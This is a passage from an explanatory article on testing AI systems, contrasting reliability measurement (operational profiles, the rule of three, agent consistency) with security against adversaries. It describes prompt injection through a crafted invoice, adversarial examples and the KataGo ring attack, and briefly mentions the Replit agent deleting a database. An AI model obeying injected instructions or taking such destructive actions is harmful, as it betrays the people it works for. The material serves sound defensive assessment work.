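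Membership inference doesn't change the model either. The attacker sends ordinary-looking inputs and studies the answers, which may all be correct. High accuracy can even come with a greater risk of leakage. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that constructed learning tasks on which a model could reach high accuracy only by memorising training data.

A backdoor changes the model, but a test set will not reveal it unless some of the test inputs contain the trigger. Similarly, if an attacker has poisoned the model to approve one supplier's invoices, testers might miss it because their test set includes no invoices from that supplier.

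Functional tests can catch some attacks. Poisoning that damages a model's performance on everything usually shows up in standard accuracy figures. Testers who measure response times might notice resource exhaustion, but only if they send inputs that cause it.

### Turning attacks into controls

An assessor can use a list of attacks to see what could go wrong, but also needs to know what to check. For this, security teams in the US government usually work from a catalogue of controls, which are safeguards that an organisation can put in place and others can verify. Kressel and colleagues start from threats in ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of attack techniques against AI, and identify 100 controls in NIST's general security catalogue that AI may affect.

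One approach divides a system into four elements: its environment (such as networks and storage), its AI platform (the software), its models and its data. For each threat, a table describes the concern, lists relevant controls for each element, and states the residual risk. In one threat, "loss of models", an attacker destroys or corrupts a model. Controls for the environment include enforcing access rules, giving each user only the privileges they need, and disabling unused functions. Controls for the platform include logging. The residual risk is that an insider with legitimate access could still do the damage, or that corruption could go unnoticed.

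SAFE-AI also supplies interview questions for each control. For the invoice assistant, an assessor might ask who can overwrite the model file and whether anyone would notice the change. If an outside company hosts the model, the assessor has to establish which parts of each control that company handles and which the customer handles. Otherwise, each may assume the other is keeping the logs.

The mapping has gaps. Kressel and colleagues warn that the attack surface for model poisoning is potentially very large, and in describing the threat they recommend access control, continual testing and baselines for normal performance. But the row for model poisoning lists only one control, which concerns the supply chain. An assessor who worked only from the control numbers would check much less than the text recommends. The mapping also has no element for the people who operate the system, although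 insiders appear repeatedly in the residual risks.

The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) takes a similar approach in its guide on tailoring its cybersecurity rules to AI. The guide groups threats by stage of a system's life, from design to monitoring, and recommends controls for each. Before choosing controls, the system's owners must decide how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would harm the mission. They then record any departures from the standard set of controls in a security plan, and a senior official uses the plan and test results to decide whether to authorise the system.

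This flexibility makes sense because a maintenance scheduler and a targeting aid don't need the same protection. But it also means a completed review shows only that the owners have dealt with the controls they selected. The DoD advises teams to re-examine a system's outputs at least every time the system comes up for reauthorisation, since it may begin to produce information that needs stronger protection than its original rating provides.

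Neither document covers reliability. Kressel and colleagues put it outside their scope, along with fairness and explainability, and the DoD guide leaves performance expectations to a separate toolkit. An AI-enabled system for reading invoices could therefore have every control that either document recommends and still frequently misread them.

### Where recorded vulnerabilities lie

Public records offer some evidence about which layers have the most known flaws. *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026), by the security software vendor Kaspersky, reports 935 recorded vulnerabilities in AI and language-model services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times the number in the last quarter of 2025. Kaspersky identifies the main problems as weak access control, faulty authentication and authorisation, and injection.

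However, the familiar software flaws lead only among classified vulnerabilities. In Kaspersky's longer report, vulnerabilities of undetermined type have been the largest category in every quarter since the start of 2025. Injection is also a broad label that can include both a traditional attack on a database and an instruction hidden in a document.

A flaw enters the count only when someone finds it, reports it and gets it registered, so the total depends partly on how hard people are looking. The tenfold rise therefore doesn't mean that AI services became ten times easier to attack. Kaspersky attributes the growth in recorded vulnerabilities across all software mainly to AI tools, which help researchers search large amounts of code and help developers write code of uneven quality. The same tools presumably affect the count for AI products.

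A popular project can also attract a lot of attention. OpenClaw had more than 200 registered vulnerabilities in the quarter, which is over a fifth of Kaspersky's 935 if that total includes all of them. A project with no recorded vulnerabilities may be secure, or nobody may have examined it.

The severity figures are also consistent with more searching. Kaspersky counted 119 critical vulnerabilities, almost five times the number at the end of 2025. Since the total grew tenfold, the critical share fell by about half, as it might if people were registering many smaller flaws they would previously have missed or ignored. But each additional critical flaw still gives an attacker a possible way in.

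The records are probably least informative about models, because jailbreaks, filter bypasses and flaws on a company's own servers often don't get a CVE number. A missing password check in downloadable software is much more likely to be recorded. Access control is therefore prominent in Kaspersky's figures partly because of what the databases accept, and partly because of where the problems are.

### Should assessors start with the software or the model?

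Lai and Spring argue for checking ordinary software first when an assessor's time is limited. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, they say that AI-specific problems are "primarily important if the AI-enabled software system is otherwise secure". An attacker who wants to change a model's output can either craft a deceptive input or break into the computer that runs the model. Attackers already know how to break into computers, so protecting the model achieves little if the server is insecure.

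Some real attacks fit this argument. Kaspersky describes the exploitation of a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, as one of the first cases of an advanced hacking group exploiting AI technology. The IPA's list also includes a July 2026 incident in which attackers abused Langflow to spread cryptocurrency miners and a worm. They appear to have wanted the computers themselves, since a miner runs whether or not the machine hosts a model. AhnLab's *Attack Technique Trend Report for Q2 2026* notes an increase in actual exploits against "AI stacks", the software on which AI applications run.

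Further evidence comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues. (A gradient shows how a small change to an input would alter a model's output, and white-box attackers use it to calculate what to change.) The paper examines a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which are fake websites built to steal passwords. According to a summary by Vassilev and colleagues, the paper found 100 pages that attackers had altered to evade the system, among 4,600 that it had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

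This finding is useful to an assessor who might otherwise concentrate on elaborate calculations and overlook simple attacks, such as blurring an image. But it is only weak evidence that assessing the model can wait, because those attackers were still targeting the model. They used crude methods because those were good enough. The sample also contained only pages the system was uncertain about, so it would have left out any page that fooled the system completely and passed as harmless.

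The argument for starting with the model is that its weaknesses are harder to remove than ordinary software flaws such as a missing password check, which a programmer can fix in an afternoon. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used learning methods have no security proofs comparable to those in modern cryptography. Most defences are used because they seem to work, and researchers have repeatedly broken ones that looked strong when first published. Nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore a stranger's instructions, and Vassilev and colleagues judge that current models remain highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection.

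Lai and Spring's examples of AI-specific attacks are inputs that make cars misbehave or hide objects from security cameras. Their argument is more convincing for those attacks than for attacks on an assistant that reads email. To change the invoice assistant's behaviour by breaking into its server, the thief would need to find a flaw and get past the company's defences, whereas he could deliver a prompt just by sending an invoice. EchoLeak worked the same way, starting with an email. When a model takes instructions from anyone who can write to it, the model may be the easiest way in even if the rest of the software is poor.

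The threat model is therefore a better guide to priorities than a general ranking of layers. If the invoice assistant's server accepts requests from anyone on the internet, the company should block that access today, because the fix is easy and strangers may already be looking for the server. But the company shouldn't wait until it has fixed the remaining software flaws to stop the assistant from paying new accounts freely. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. The company should therefore use ordinary software to check new bank accounts, so that an assessor can test whether the check still works when the model is wrong.

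## What does reliability testing measure?

The company needs a reliability test to find out how often the invoice assistant fails in ordinary work, because security controls don't measure this. In the standard method, software engineers specify what counts as correct behaviour, describe the work the system will handle in use, draw test cases from that work, count the failures and infer a failure rate.

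A poor definition of failure can make a bad system look good. The Department of Defense gives the example of a device that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the specification rewards only detecting attacks, the device may learn to raise so many false alarms that nobody can use it. The invoice company could make a similar mistake. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a system behaves reliably when it recognises that it can't support an answer and passes the case to a person. That is sensible when a total is blurred, but by this definition an assistant that referred every invoice to a clerk would have a perfect record. The company should therefore count referrals as well as wrong payments.

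The description of the expected work is called an **operational profile**. Musa (1999), a software engineer who helped develop the method, defines it as a complete set of a system's functions with the probability of each. In his example of a telephone service, Fone Follower, 15% of operations are fax calls. The invoice company could build a profile by sorting last year's mail into kinds, such as typed and handwritten invoices, and calculating each kind's share. Testers then draw cases at random in those proportions.

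The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would do. A table by Musa, which RIT, a US university, has used in teaching, sets a target of at most one failure per 1,000 hours of operation, or about every six weeks, when a failure costs $1,000. When a failure kills hundreds of people, the target is at most one per billion hours.

Functional testing checks each requirement, but it doesn't by itself show how often the system will work correctly. A company with forty requirements might run forty tests. If thirty-nine pass, the assistant won't necessarily handle 97.5% of invoices correctly, because nobody chose the tests in proportion to how often each situation arises. The failed test might concern a currency the company sees once a year, or the scanned invoices that arrive every morning. RIT's *Software Reliability Engineering* describes defects as the developer's view of quality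 and failures in typical use as the user's view.

The company also needs functional tests, because a random sample may miss a rare but important case. Both kinds of testing depend on the requirements, which the National Academies call subjective statements of what a system should do. If the company left out a requirement not to pay the same invoice twice, a double payment would not count as a failure in either kind of test.

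### What 3,000 flawless invoices show

Suppose the company draws 3,000 invoices at random and the assistant handles all of them correctly. Its failure rate might be zero, but a system that fails occasionally can also get through 3,000 invoices by luck. If the true failure rate is p and the draws are independent, the chance of n invoices without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

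(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, which is known as the **rule of three**. For the invoice assistant, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. An assistant with a higher failure rate would make at least one error in more than 95% of such tests.

A bound of 0.1% may not be good enough, since it allows for 50 errors a year if the company receives 50,000 invoices. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the company would need to process 30,000 invoices without an error. Confirming Musa's target of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, so nobody could do it by this kind of testing alone.

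If the assistant had made one error in the 3,000 invoices, the upper bound would be about 0.16%. Fixing the cause and rerunning the same invoices would not bring the bound back to 0.1%, because the engineers would have adjusted the system to that sample and would need to draw a new one.

The bound also applies only to the whole mix of invoices. It is much weaker for the rarer kinds, as this example of a profile shows:

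| Kind of invoice | Share of the mail | Expected number in 3,000 | 95% upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, regular supplier | 70% | 2,100 | 0.14% |
| Scanned, regular supplier | 20% | 600 | 0.5% |
| Typed or scanned, new supplier | 8% | 240 | 1.2% |
| Handwritten | 2% | 60 | 5% |

The calculation assumes independent draws. Suppose the company has 1,000 suppliers but takes all 3,000 invoices from twenty of them. If each supplier uses a single layout, the test may reveal little more than twenty trials would. Twenty trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 14%.

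Reliability testing also requires someone who can tell correct results from incorrect ones. If the clerks who check the results notice only half of the errors, the upper bound on the error rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

The system in use must be the one the company tested. Pan and colleagues warn that a change to the model, prompt, tools or data may invalidate earlier evidence, and say that engineers should retest whatever the change affects. This is hard for a company that rents its model over the internet, because the provider may update the model without the company noticing.

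Finally, the profile must match the work the assistant goes on to do, which is often the hardest assumption to maintain.

### What learned models change

A common measure of reliability for machinery is mean time between failures, the average operating time from one failure to the next. The Department of Defense tells its testers to expect reliability to be more complicated to measure in systems that use machine learning. Software doesn't wear out, and a learned model's errors are unpredictable in both timing and size. A simple average also gives equal weight to a misreading that costs five cents and one that costs €5,000. Testers will therefore need new measures, and the department wants them to keep a system's whole reliability history.

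Operating hours are often the wrong unit for measuring reliability. An assistant that runs all night without receiving mail adds to its operating time but provides no evidence about how well it reads invoices. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest counting calls to the algorithm instead, or miles driven for a self-driving car. For agents, Pan and colleagues add hours spent on tasks and the number of tool calls.

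A list of failures doesn't give a failure rate unless we also know how many times the system worked. Hong and colleagues classed 72 of the 126 incidents then in a public database of AI failures as related to reliability, and 29 of those 72 involved deaths or injuries. But the database collects news reports, which rarely include the number of times the same system worked.

Learned models are also brittle, meaning that a tiny change in the input can sharply change the output. An aircraft's performance mostly varies smoothly, so engineers can test it at several speeds and estimate what happens in between. Where it doesn't, as near the speed of sound, they can predict this from physics. The Department of Defense says that in most cases no comparable theory predicts where a learned model will fail, and that bad results can be scattered among good ones. Estimating performance between test points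 therefore tends to make models look more predictable than they are.

Random sampling avoids part of this problem. The rule of three doesn't assume that performance varies smoothly, so the 0.1% bound holds even if the failures are scattered unpredictably through the company's mail. However, the bound covers only how often failures happen, not which invoices will fail or how bad the worst error could be. The Department of Defense advises testers to assess average and worst-case performance separately.

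A test that checks only final results can also miss failures in how the system reached them. If the assistant pays the right amount without checking the purchase order, Pan and colleagues would count that as a failure because the process was unacceptable. Testers need a record of the assistant's actions to detect this.

Adding a second model to check the first may help less than the company expects. If two checks each miss 1% of errors independently, both will miss only 0.01%. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents using the same model tended to fail together, so engineers can't multiply the rates. A digit too blurred for one copy of the model will probably be too blurred for the other.

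### Testing agents more than once

An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so testers need to run each task several times. Researchers use two measures: **pass@k**, the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds, and **pass^k**, the share on which all k runs succeed.

Suppose one agent always completes the same nine tasks in ten, while another has a 90% chance of completing any task. Both succeed 90% of the time on average. The first agent's pass^5, the chance that all five runs of a task succeed, is 90%, but the second agent's is only 0.9⁵, or 59%. The second agent's pass@5, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds, is nearly 100%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can ask for five drafts and keep the best, but not to a company whose agent sends payments, because each payment takes effect when it is sent.

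*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers took 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants whose questions can require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The other tasks came from τ-bench, where the agent deals with a simulated customer and can do things like change a booking or issue a refund. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, injected faults into about a fifth of the tool calls and changed details such as date formats.

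Researchers measured consistency by taking the share of successful runs on each task, p̂, and calculating (2p̂ − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that approves a valid refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent is usually right or usually wrong, so researchers can separate inconsistency from lack of ability.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or outperformed larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' results vary more because these models have more ways of attempting a task. Most agents coped well with faulty tools, but many were still sensitive to a reworded request. An earlier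 account of the work, *New Paper*, gave outcome consistency scores from 30% to 75%, but the researchers have since acknowledged a mistake in the preprint's formula, so those scores may be inaccurate.

The study also asked agents how confident they were after each task. An agent is **calibrated** if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated. But an agent that reports 70% confidence on every invoice and is right on 70% of them is calibrated, and its confidence still doesn't help the company decide which invoices a clerk should check. That requires **discrimination**, which means being more confident when right than when wrong. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

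τ-bench also shows why testers need a dependable answer key. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Agents scored better on these than on the full set, and their calibration improved as well, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. Even on the corrected tasks, the most common rule violations involved incorrect charges or refunds, which should concern anyone planning to automate payments.

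Five runs are enough to reveal an agent whose results often vary, but they will usually miss a rare failure. An agent with a 5% chance of failing a task will pass all five runs 77% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues believe that measures like theirs could have identified the weakness behind the Replit database deletion before release. That might be true if the agent often ignored instructions, but testing would probably have missed a deletion that happened once in a thousand sessions.

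Reliability needs to be measured separately from capability because two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. If an agent always fails on handwritten invoices, the company can send those to a clerk, which it can't do if the failures vary from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but the agents they tested were far from perfect.

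Rabanser and colleagues say such scores do not measure reliability in the engineer's sense, which requires a definition of failure, a profile of expected use and a fixed set of conditions. They argue that all three are unclear for an agent that may encounter any web page or instruction, and offer their scores as a working substitute. Pan and colleagues are more confident that established methods can be adapted. Their case is stronger for narrower jobs, because a company can describe a year of invoices fairly well, but not everything people might ask a general assistant to do.

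### When conditions change

Even a good profile goes out of date through **natural distribution shift**, a change in a system's inputs or conditions that nobody makes in order to cause a failure. Snow may cover the road markings that a self-driving car relied on in summer tests, or a new supplier may use an unfamiliar layout. Sometimes the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes, as when a new tax rate makes last year's correct total wrong. Hong and colleagues attribute many prediction errors to differences between training conditions and conditions of use.

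A small shift in the mix of work can greatly change the failure rate. Suppose the assistant misreads 4% of handwritten invoices and makes no other errors. When handwritten invoices are 2% of the mail, the overall failure rate is 0.08%, and a sample of 3,000 has about a 9% chance of containing no errors. If the company then starts buying from small farms and the handwritten share rises to 20%, the failure rate becomes 0.8%, eight times the upper bound from the test, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

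Hong and colleagues treat the training data as part of a system's environment, so an object missing from the data lies outside the intended conditions. This approach helps explain why a model failed, but it is a poor way to decide what to test, because suppliers don't know or care which layouts were in the training data. The Department of Defense asks whether the data cover the whole intended mission and are statistically representative of it.

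Testers can include foreseeable changes by widening the profile. They can roughly estimate how often a car will encounter snow from weather records, and how many new suppliers to expect from the company's buying plans. They have no such basis for estimating how often an adversary will send an input chosen to make the system fail.

The company has to monitor the assistant in use to catch changes that nobody foresaw. If clerks recheck 100 random payments a month, they have only about a 55% chance of seeing an error in the first month after the failure rate rises to 0.8%. Watching the incoming mail would be quicker, because a jump in the share of handwritten invoices would be obvious within days. The company could then send those invoices to a clerk while it tested the assistant on a new sample.

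## Why can a system that passes reliability tests still be insecure?

Suppose the invoice assistant has handled 3,000 randomly chosen invoices without an error, so the company can be fairly confident that it fails on no more than 0.1% of ordinary invoices. The thief's invoice with the grey line may still work, because the test measured only how often the assistant fails on the invoices that suppliers usually send. The thief can choose what to send, and he needs only one invoice that the assistant gets wrong.

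### Average failure and worst outcome

Let L(x) be the loss the company should expect when the assistant handles an invoice x. If the company simply counts failures, L(x) is the probability that x causes one. Let P(x) be the share of such invoices in the operational profile, the mix of work the company expects in ordinary use. Reliability concerns the average loss over that mix:

average loss = Σ P(x) · L(x)

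Security concerns the worst loss that an adversary could bring about. If A is the set of everything the threat model lets the adversary do, then

worst-case loss = max L(a), over all a in A

The first formula weights each loss by how common the invoice is, so a failure on a rare invoice hardly counts. P doesn't appear in the second formula because the thief doesn't pick invoices at random from the company's mail.

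Suppose one in a million invoices in the ordinary mail is crafted like his, and each crafted invoice has a 2% chance of redirecting a payment. Crafted invoices then add 0.000001 × 0.02, or two in a hundred million, to the assistant's failure rate. At 50,000 invoices a year, the company would expect one such theft every thousand years. But the thief sends only crafted invoices, so each one he sends has a 2% chance of succeeding.

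A larger random sample would not help much. A test of 3,000 invoices has about a 0.3% chance of including a crafted invoice, and the assistant would probably handle that one correctly. The company would need to test about three million invoices, or sixty years of mail, to have a 95% chance of including one. If the thief hasn't written to the company yet, no sample of past mail will contain his invoice.

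Random sampling can estimate a system's average performance, but assessing its worst case takes a deliberate search for bad inputs, or a proof that none exist within some limit. The Department of Defense says in its guidebook that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and it recommends supplementing physical testing with formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous techniques.

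### How repeated attempts add up

A 2% chance of success may sound low, but the thief can try again. If he sends 200 crafted invoices and each is an independent try, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

His chance passes 50% with the 35th invoice. Sending them costs him almost nothing, and one success pays for all the failures.

The calculation assumes the tries are independent, which they may not be. If the assistant always responds to the same text in the same way, sending one invoice 200 times is no better than sending it once. The thief would have to vary the wording, and all 200 could still fail if every version relied on a trick the assistant never falls for.

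His chances may also be better than calculated, because he can learn from his failures. Suppose the assistant gives a reason for rejecting each invoice, and after 20 failures the thief has worked out a wording that succeeds 10% of the time. His chance of at least one success in 50 total tries rises from 64% to 97%.

Detection helps the company. Suppose each failed try has a 10% chance of alerting a clerk, who then blocks the thief for good. His chance of ever succeeding falls from near certainty to about 17%, because the clerk will probably notice him first. But if the clerk blocks only his email address, he can keep trying from a new account. With five addresses, his chance rises to about 60%.

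Detection is less useful against someone who can practise elsewhere. If the assistant runs on a model that anyone can rent, the thief can set up his own copy, fail a thousand times in private and send the company only the invoice that worked, so the company's records would show none of the failed attempts.

Ordinary faults don't build up this way, because a supplier whose poor scan causes an underpayment has no reason to send more poor scans.

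### Programming Satan's computer

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) described this difference in cryptographic protocols, which are exchanges of messages that computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions. People regularly found errors in well-known protocols, sometimes years after the protocols were published, even though a protocol may have only two to five messages.

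Anderson and Needham attributed the problem to a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. They wrote that the designer's task is in effect to program a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

In his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, the security writer Schneier describes writing a reliable program as programming "Murphy's computer", because the programmer has to cope with random errors and mistakes. The name comes from the saying that anything that can go wrong will.

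The difference matters a lot when a system relies on several safeguards. Suppose one invoice in a hundred has a misleading total, one purchase order in a hundred is loose enough to let it pass, and the clerk who would notice is away one day in a hundred. If these are independent, all three coincide once in a million invoices, and the company can reasonably accept the risk. But an adversary can make them coincide by writing a misleading total, choosing a loose purchase order and waiting for the clerk's holiday, so the company can't estimate the risk of an attack by multiplying the three probabilities.

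Anderson and Needham's example also shows that this problem can arise without learned models. The protocol has only three messages, and an engineer can read all of it in a few minutes. Learned models make the problem worse mainly because nobody can read them in the same way.

### Do attacks come from ordinary errors?

Image classifiers provided much of the early evidence that a learned model can be both accurate and easy to fool. An **adversarial example** is the altered input in an evasion attack, such as a road sign with stickers on it. Adversarial examples surprised many researchers because the same classifiers were right about nearly every unaltered picture.

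Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples should not have been surprising. They connected these examples to a much more ordinary fault, the mistakes classifiers make on images with random noise. If the argument is right, reliability and security are more closely related than the two formulas suggest.

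Their argument begins with a linear model, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Take a picture that the model classifies correctly and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n numbers. Suppose the model gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. The distance from the original picture to the nearest error is then

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23.

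A typical noisy copy is much further away, at a distance of about σ√n. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, has 3,072 numbers, so this distance is 5.54. The model therefore classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly even though there is an error more than twenty times closer to the original than they are. Random noise rarely moves a picture towards that error because there are so many other directions, but an adversary can calculate the right direction and change the picture accordingly.

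Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the formula still held for them. It was close for most of the test pictures. In one case, a network mistook 0.21% of noisy copies of a picture for a frog. Those copies were typically at a distance of 2.22 from the original, but a deliberate search found an error at a distance of 0.159, about fourteen times closer. Ford and colleagues also used a theorem to show that, for any model, a given error rate in this kind of noise puts an upper limit on how far a typical noisy picture can be from the nearest error.

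This means reducing ordinary errors under noise should make attacks harder, and this mostly held in the experiments. Models trained on noisy pictures resisted small malicious changes somewhat better, and models trained on malicious changes did better in noise. However, by the linear formula, cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only roughly doubles the distance an attacker has to go to reach the nearest error, from 0.23 to about 0.48.

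Ford and colleagues also examined published defences against adversarial examples that had already turned out not to work, and found that none of them improved performance in noise. Measuring errors in noise can therefore help spot a defence that only appears to work, and it is much easier than searching for the nearest error.

The result applies only to small changes that leave the correct answer the same, and it had at least one exception, a model for reading handwritten digits that had become more resistant to small changes without improving in noise. It also has little to do with prompt injection. Speckle on a scan won't realistically produce a new bank account number and an instruction to pay it, so the company couldn't have used the assistant's error rate on speckled scans to predict the problem with the grey line. The result is good reason to think that an image classifier that makes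 mistakes in noise is also open to attack, but it doesn't show that a system with very few ordinary errors is safe.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether much better average performance also makes a system secure, using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human.

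Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could look up what KataGo's network would do in any position but could not see or change the network's parameters. In the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early by passing. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead. Training the adversary used 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing at the wrong time, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the corrected program.

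A test for only the early-passing trick would have correctly shown that the flaw was gone. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the corrected program, they found another flaw. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The original KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to it, even with enough look-ahead to be much stronger than the best human players. More look-ahead helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million search steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

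Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it had learned to reach positions that KataGo misjudged and that competent opponents would not normally create. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before it lost the ring.

A Go expert on the research team then studied the adversary's games and learned the trick. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

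Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either flaw before. Those years of ordinary play amounted to a very large reliability test, which KataGo passed because the positions that defeated it were very unlikely to come up.

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Their threat model also favoured the attacker, who could practise against a copy of the program that never changed. This is realistic for software anyone can download, but less so for a service whose owner watches for strange behaviour. On the other hand, Go programs should have been easy to secure, since an opponent has few legal moves and self-play already trains the program against an opponent trying to win.

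KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one later version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, examined that defence and two others:

- Against the version of May 2024, which had studied many ring positions, a newly trained adversary won 56% of games with a larger ring, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, at 512 steps, with a different trick in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.
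- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo trained against it. The final program beat all the adversaries it had trained against. A new one then won 81% of games at 512 steps, after using less than 5% as much computation as the defence.
- They also trained a program with a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. It too lost to ring attacks.

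Each defence worked on the attacks it was built for, so it would have passed a test that used those attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because a program that always plays against an opponent with its own strength and habits may never explore the positions it misjudges. A company that tests its assistant only on invoices from honest suppliers has much the same problem.

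### Scoring an agent with and without an attacker

Testers can make a similar comparison for an agent that reads documents and uses tools. They first record how many ordinary tasks it completes. Then they repeat the tasks with a hostile instruction hidden in something the agent has to read, and record how often it still completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's. How often it carries out the attacker's task is the **attack success rate**, the share of attempts that reach a stated goal under stated conditions.

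All of these figures are necessary because each can mislead alone. An agent that stops work whenever it sees a suspicious sentence will have a low attack success rate, but anyone who can send it an email can shut it down. A weak agent may also have a low rate because it can't carry out the attacker's task. If it can't complete a bank transfer when the company asks, it probably can't complete one for an attacker either. Upgrading to a more capable model might then raise both the ordinary score and the attack success rate.

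An attack success rate is usually an average too. Suppose testers try ten kinds of hidden instruction, equally often, and report that 2% succeed. Each kind might work 2% of the time, or nine kinds might never work and the tenth might work 20% of the time. In the second case, a thief who finds the tenth kind has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The company should ask for the success rate of the most successful attack as well as the average, and even that is only a lower limit on what a more inventive adversary could achieve.

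### Can security be measured in the same way as reliability?

Some researchers have tried to measure security much as engineers measure reliability. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) were dissatisfied with official ratings such as the US government's Orange Book levels, which reflected how many safeguards a system's developers had put in. An owner could not tell from these ratings how well the system would resist attack in use, or even be sure that a higher-rated system would resist better than a lower-rated one.

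In the scheme proposed by Littlewood and colleagues, a security breach corresponds to a failure, and a vulnerability to a fault. Reliability engineers can count failures per hour because a working system is always exposed to its own faults, but a system with serious vulnerabilities can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. The scheme therefore replaces time with the effort an attacker puts in, including money, skill, hours of work and any practice on another system. A bribe also counts as effort, because a larger one is more likely to succeed even though offering it takes only a moment.

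If E is the effort needed to achieve the next breach, the security of the system is

R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that it withstands an attack of effort e. In the invoice example, if each crafted invoice counts as one unit of effort, R(200) is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. The formula has the same form as the standard one for reliability, in which R(t) is the probability that a machine runs for time t without failing.

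In the simplest version, every unit of effort has the same chance of success, as in the 200 invoices. Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons to doubt this. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, which should make later efforts less productive, but they also learn as they go, which should have the opposite effect. These might roughly cancel out, and the researchers left that to experiment. They also raised the possibility that some systems would survive unlimited effort, in which case R(e) would never fall to zero.

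More seriously, attacks have no fixed operational profile. Engineers can in principle list all the inputs a machine might receive in ordinary use, but an attacker may succeed by inventing something nobody had thought of. Attackers also give up on methods that fail, so the mix of attacks keeps changing in response to the system.

Failed attacks can also be valuable to an attacker. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone guessing passwords from a finite list without repeating any. Each wrong guess shortens the list, and she could sell what she has learned to another attacker, who would then need less effort. A thousand failed guesses bring the attacker closer to getting in, though the system's owner might take them as evidence that it is secure.

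Littlewood and colleagues said they were far from a theory that could assign such measures to real systems. They suggested having "tame" attackers attack a real system and recording their effort. Some of them took part in a pilot experiment with Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993). In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) later used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard methods, and finally have to invent new ones.

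During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the chance of success were constant. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability models might apply. This supports the idea, but only for the phase in which attackers use known methods. The KataGo flaws would have belonged to the third phase, in which Jonsson and Olovsson expected few successes. Even one success there can be serious, because other people can copy it.

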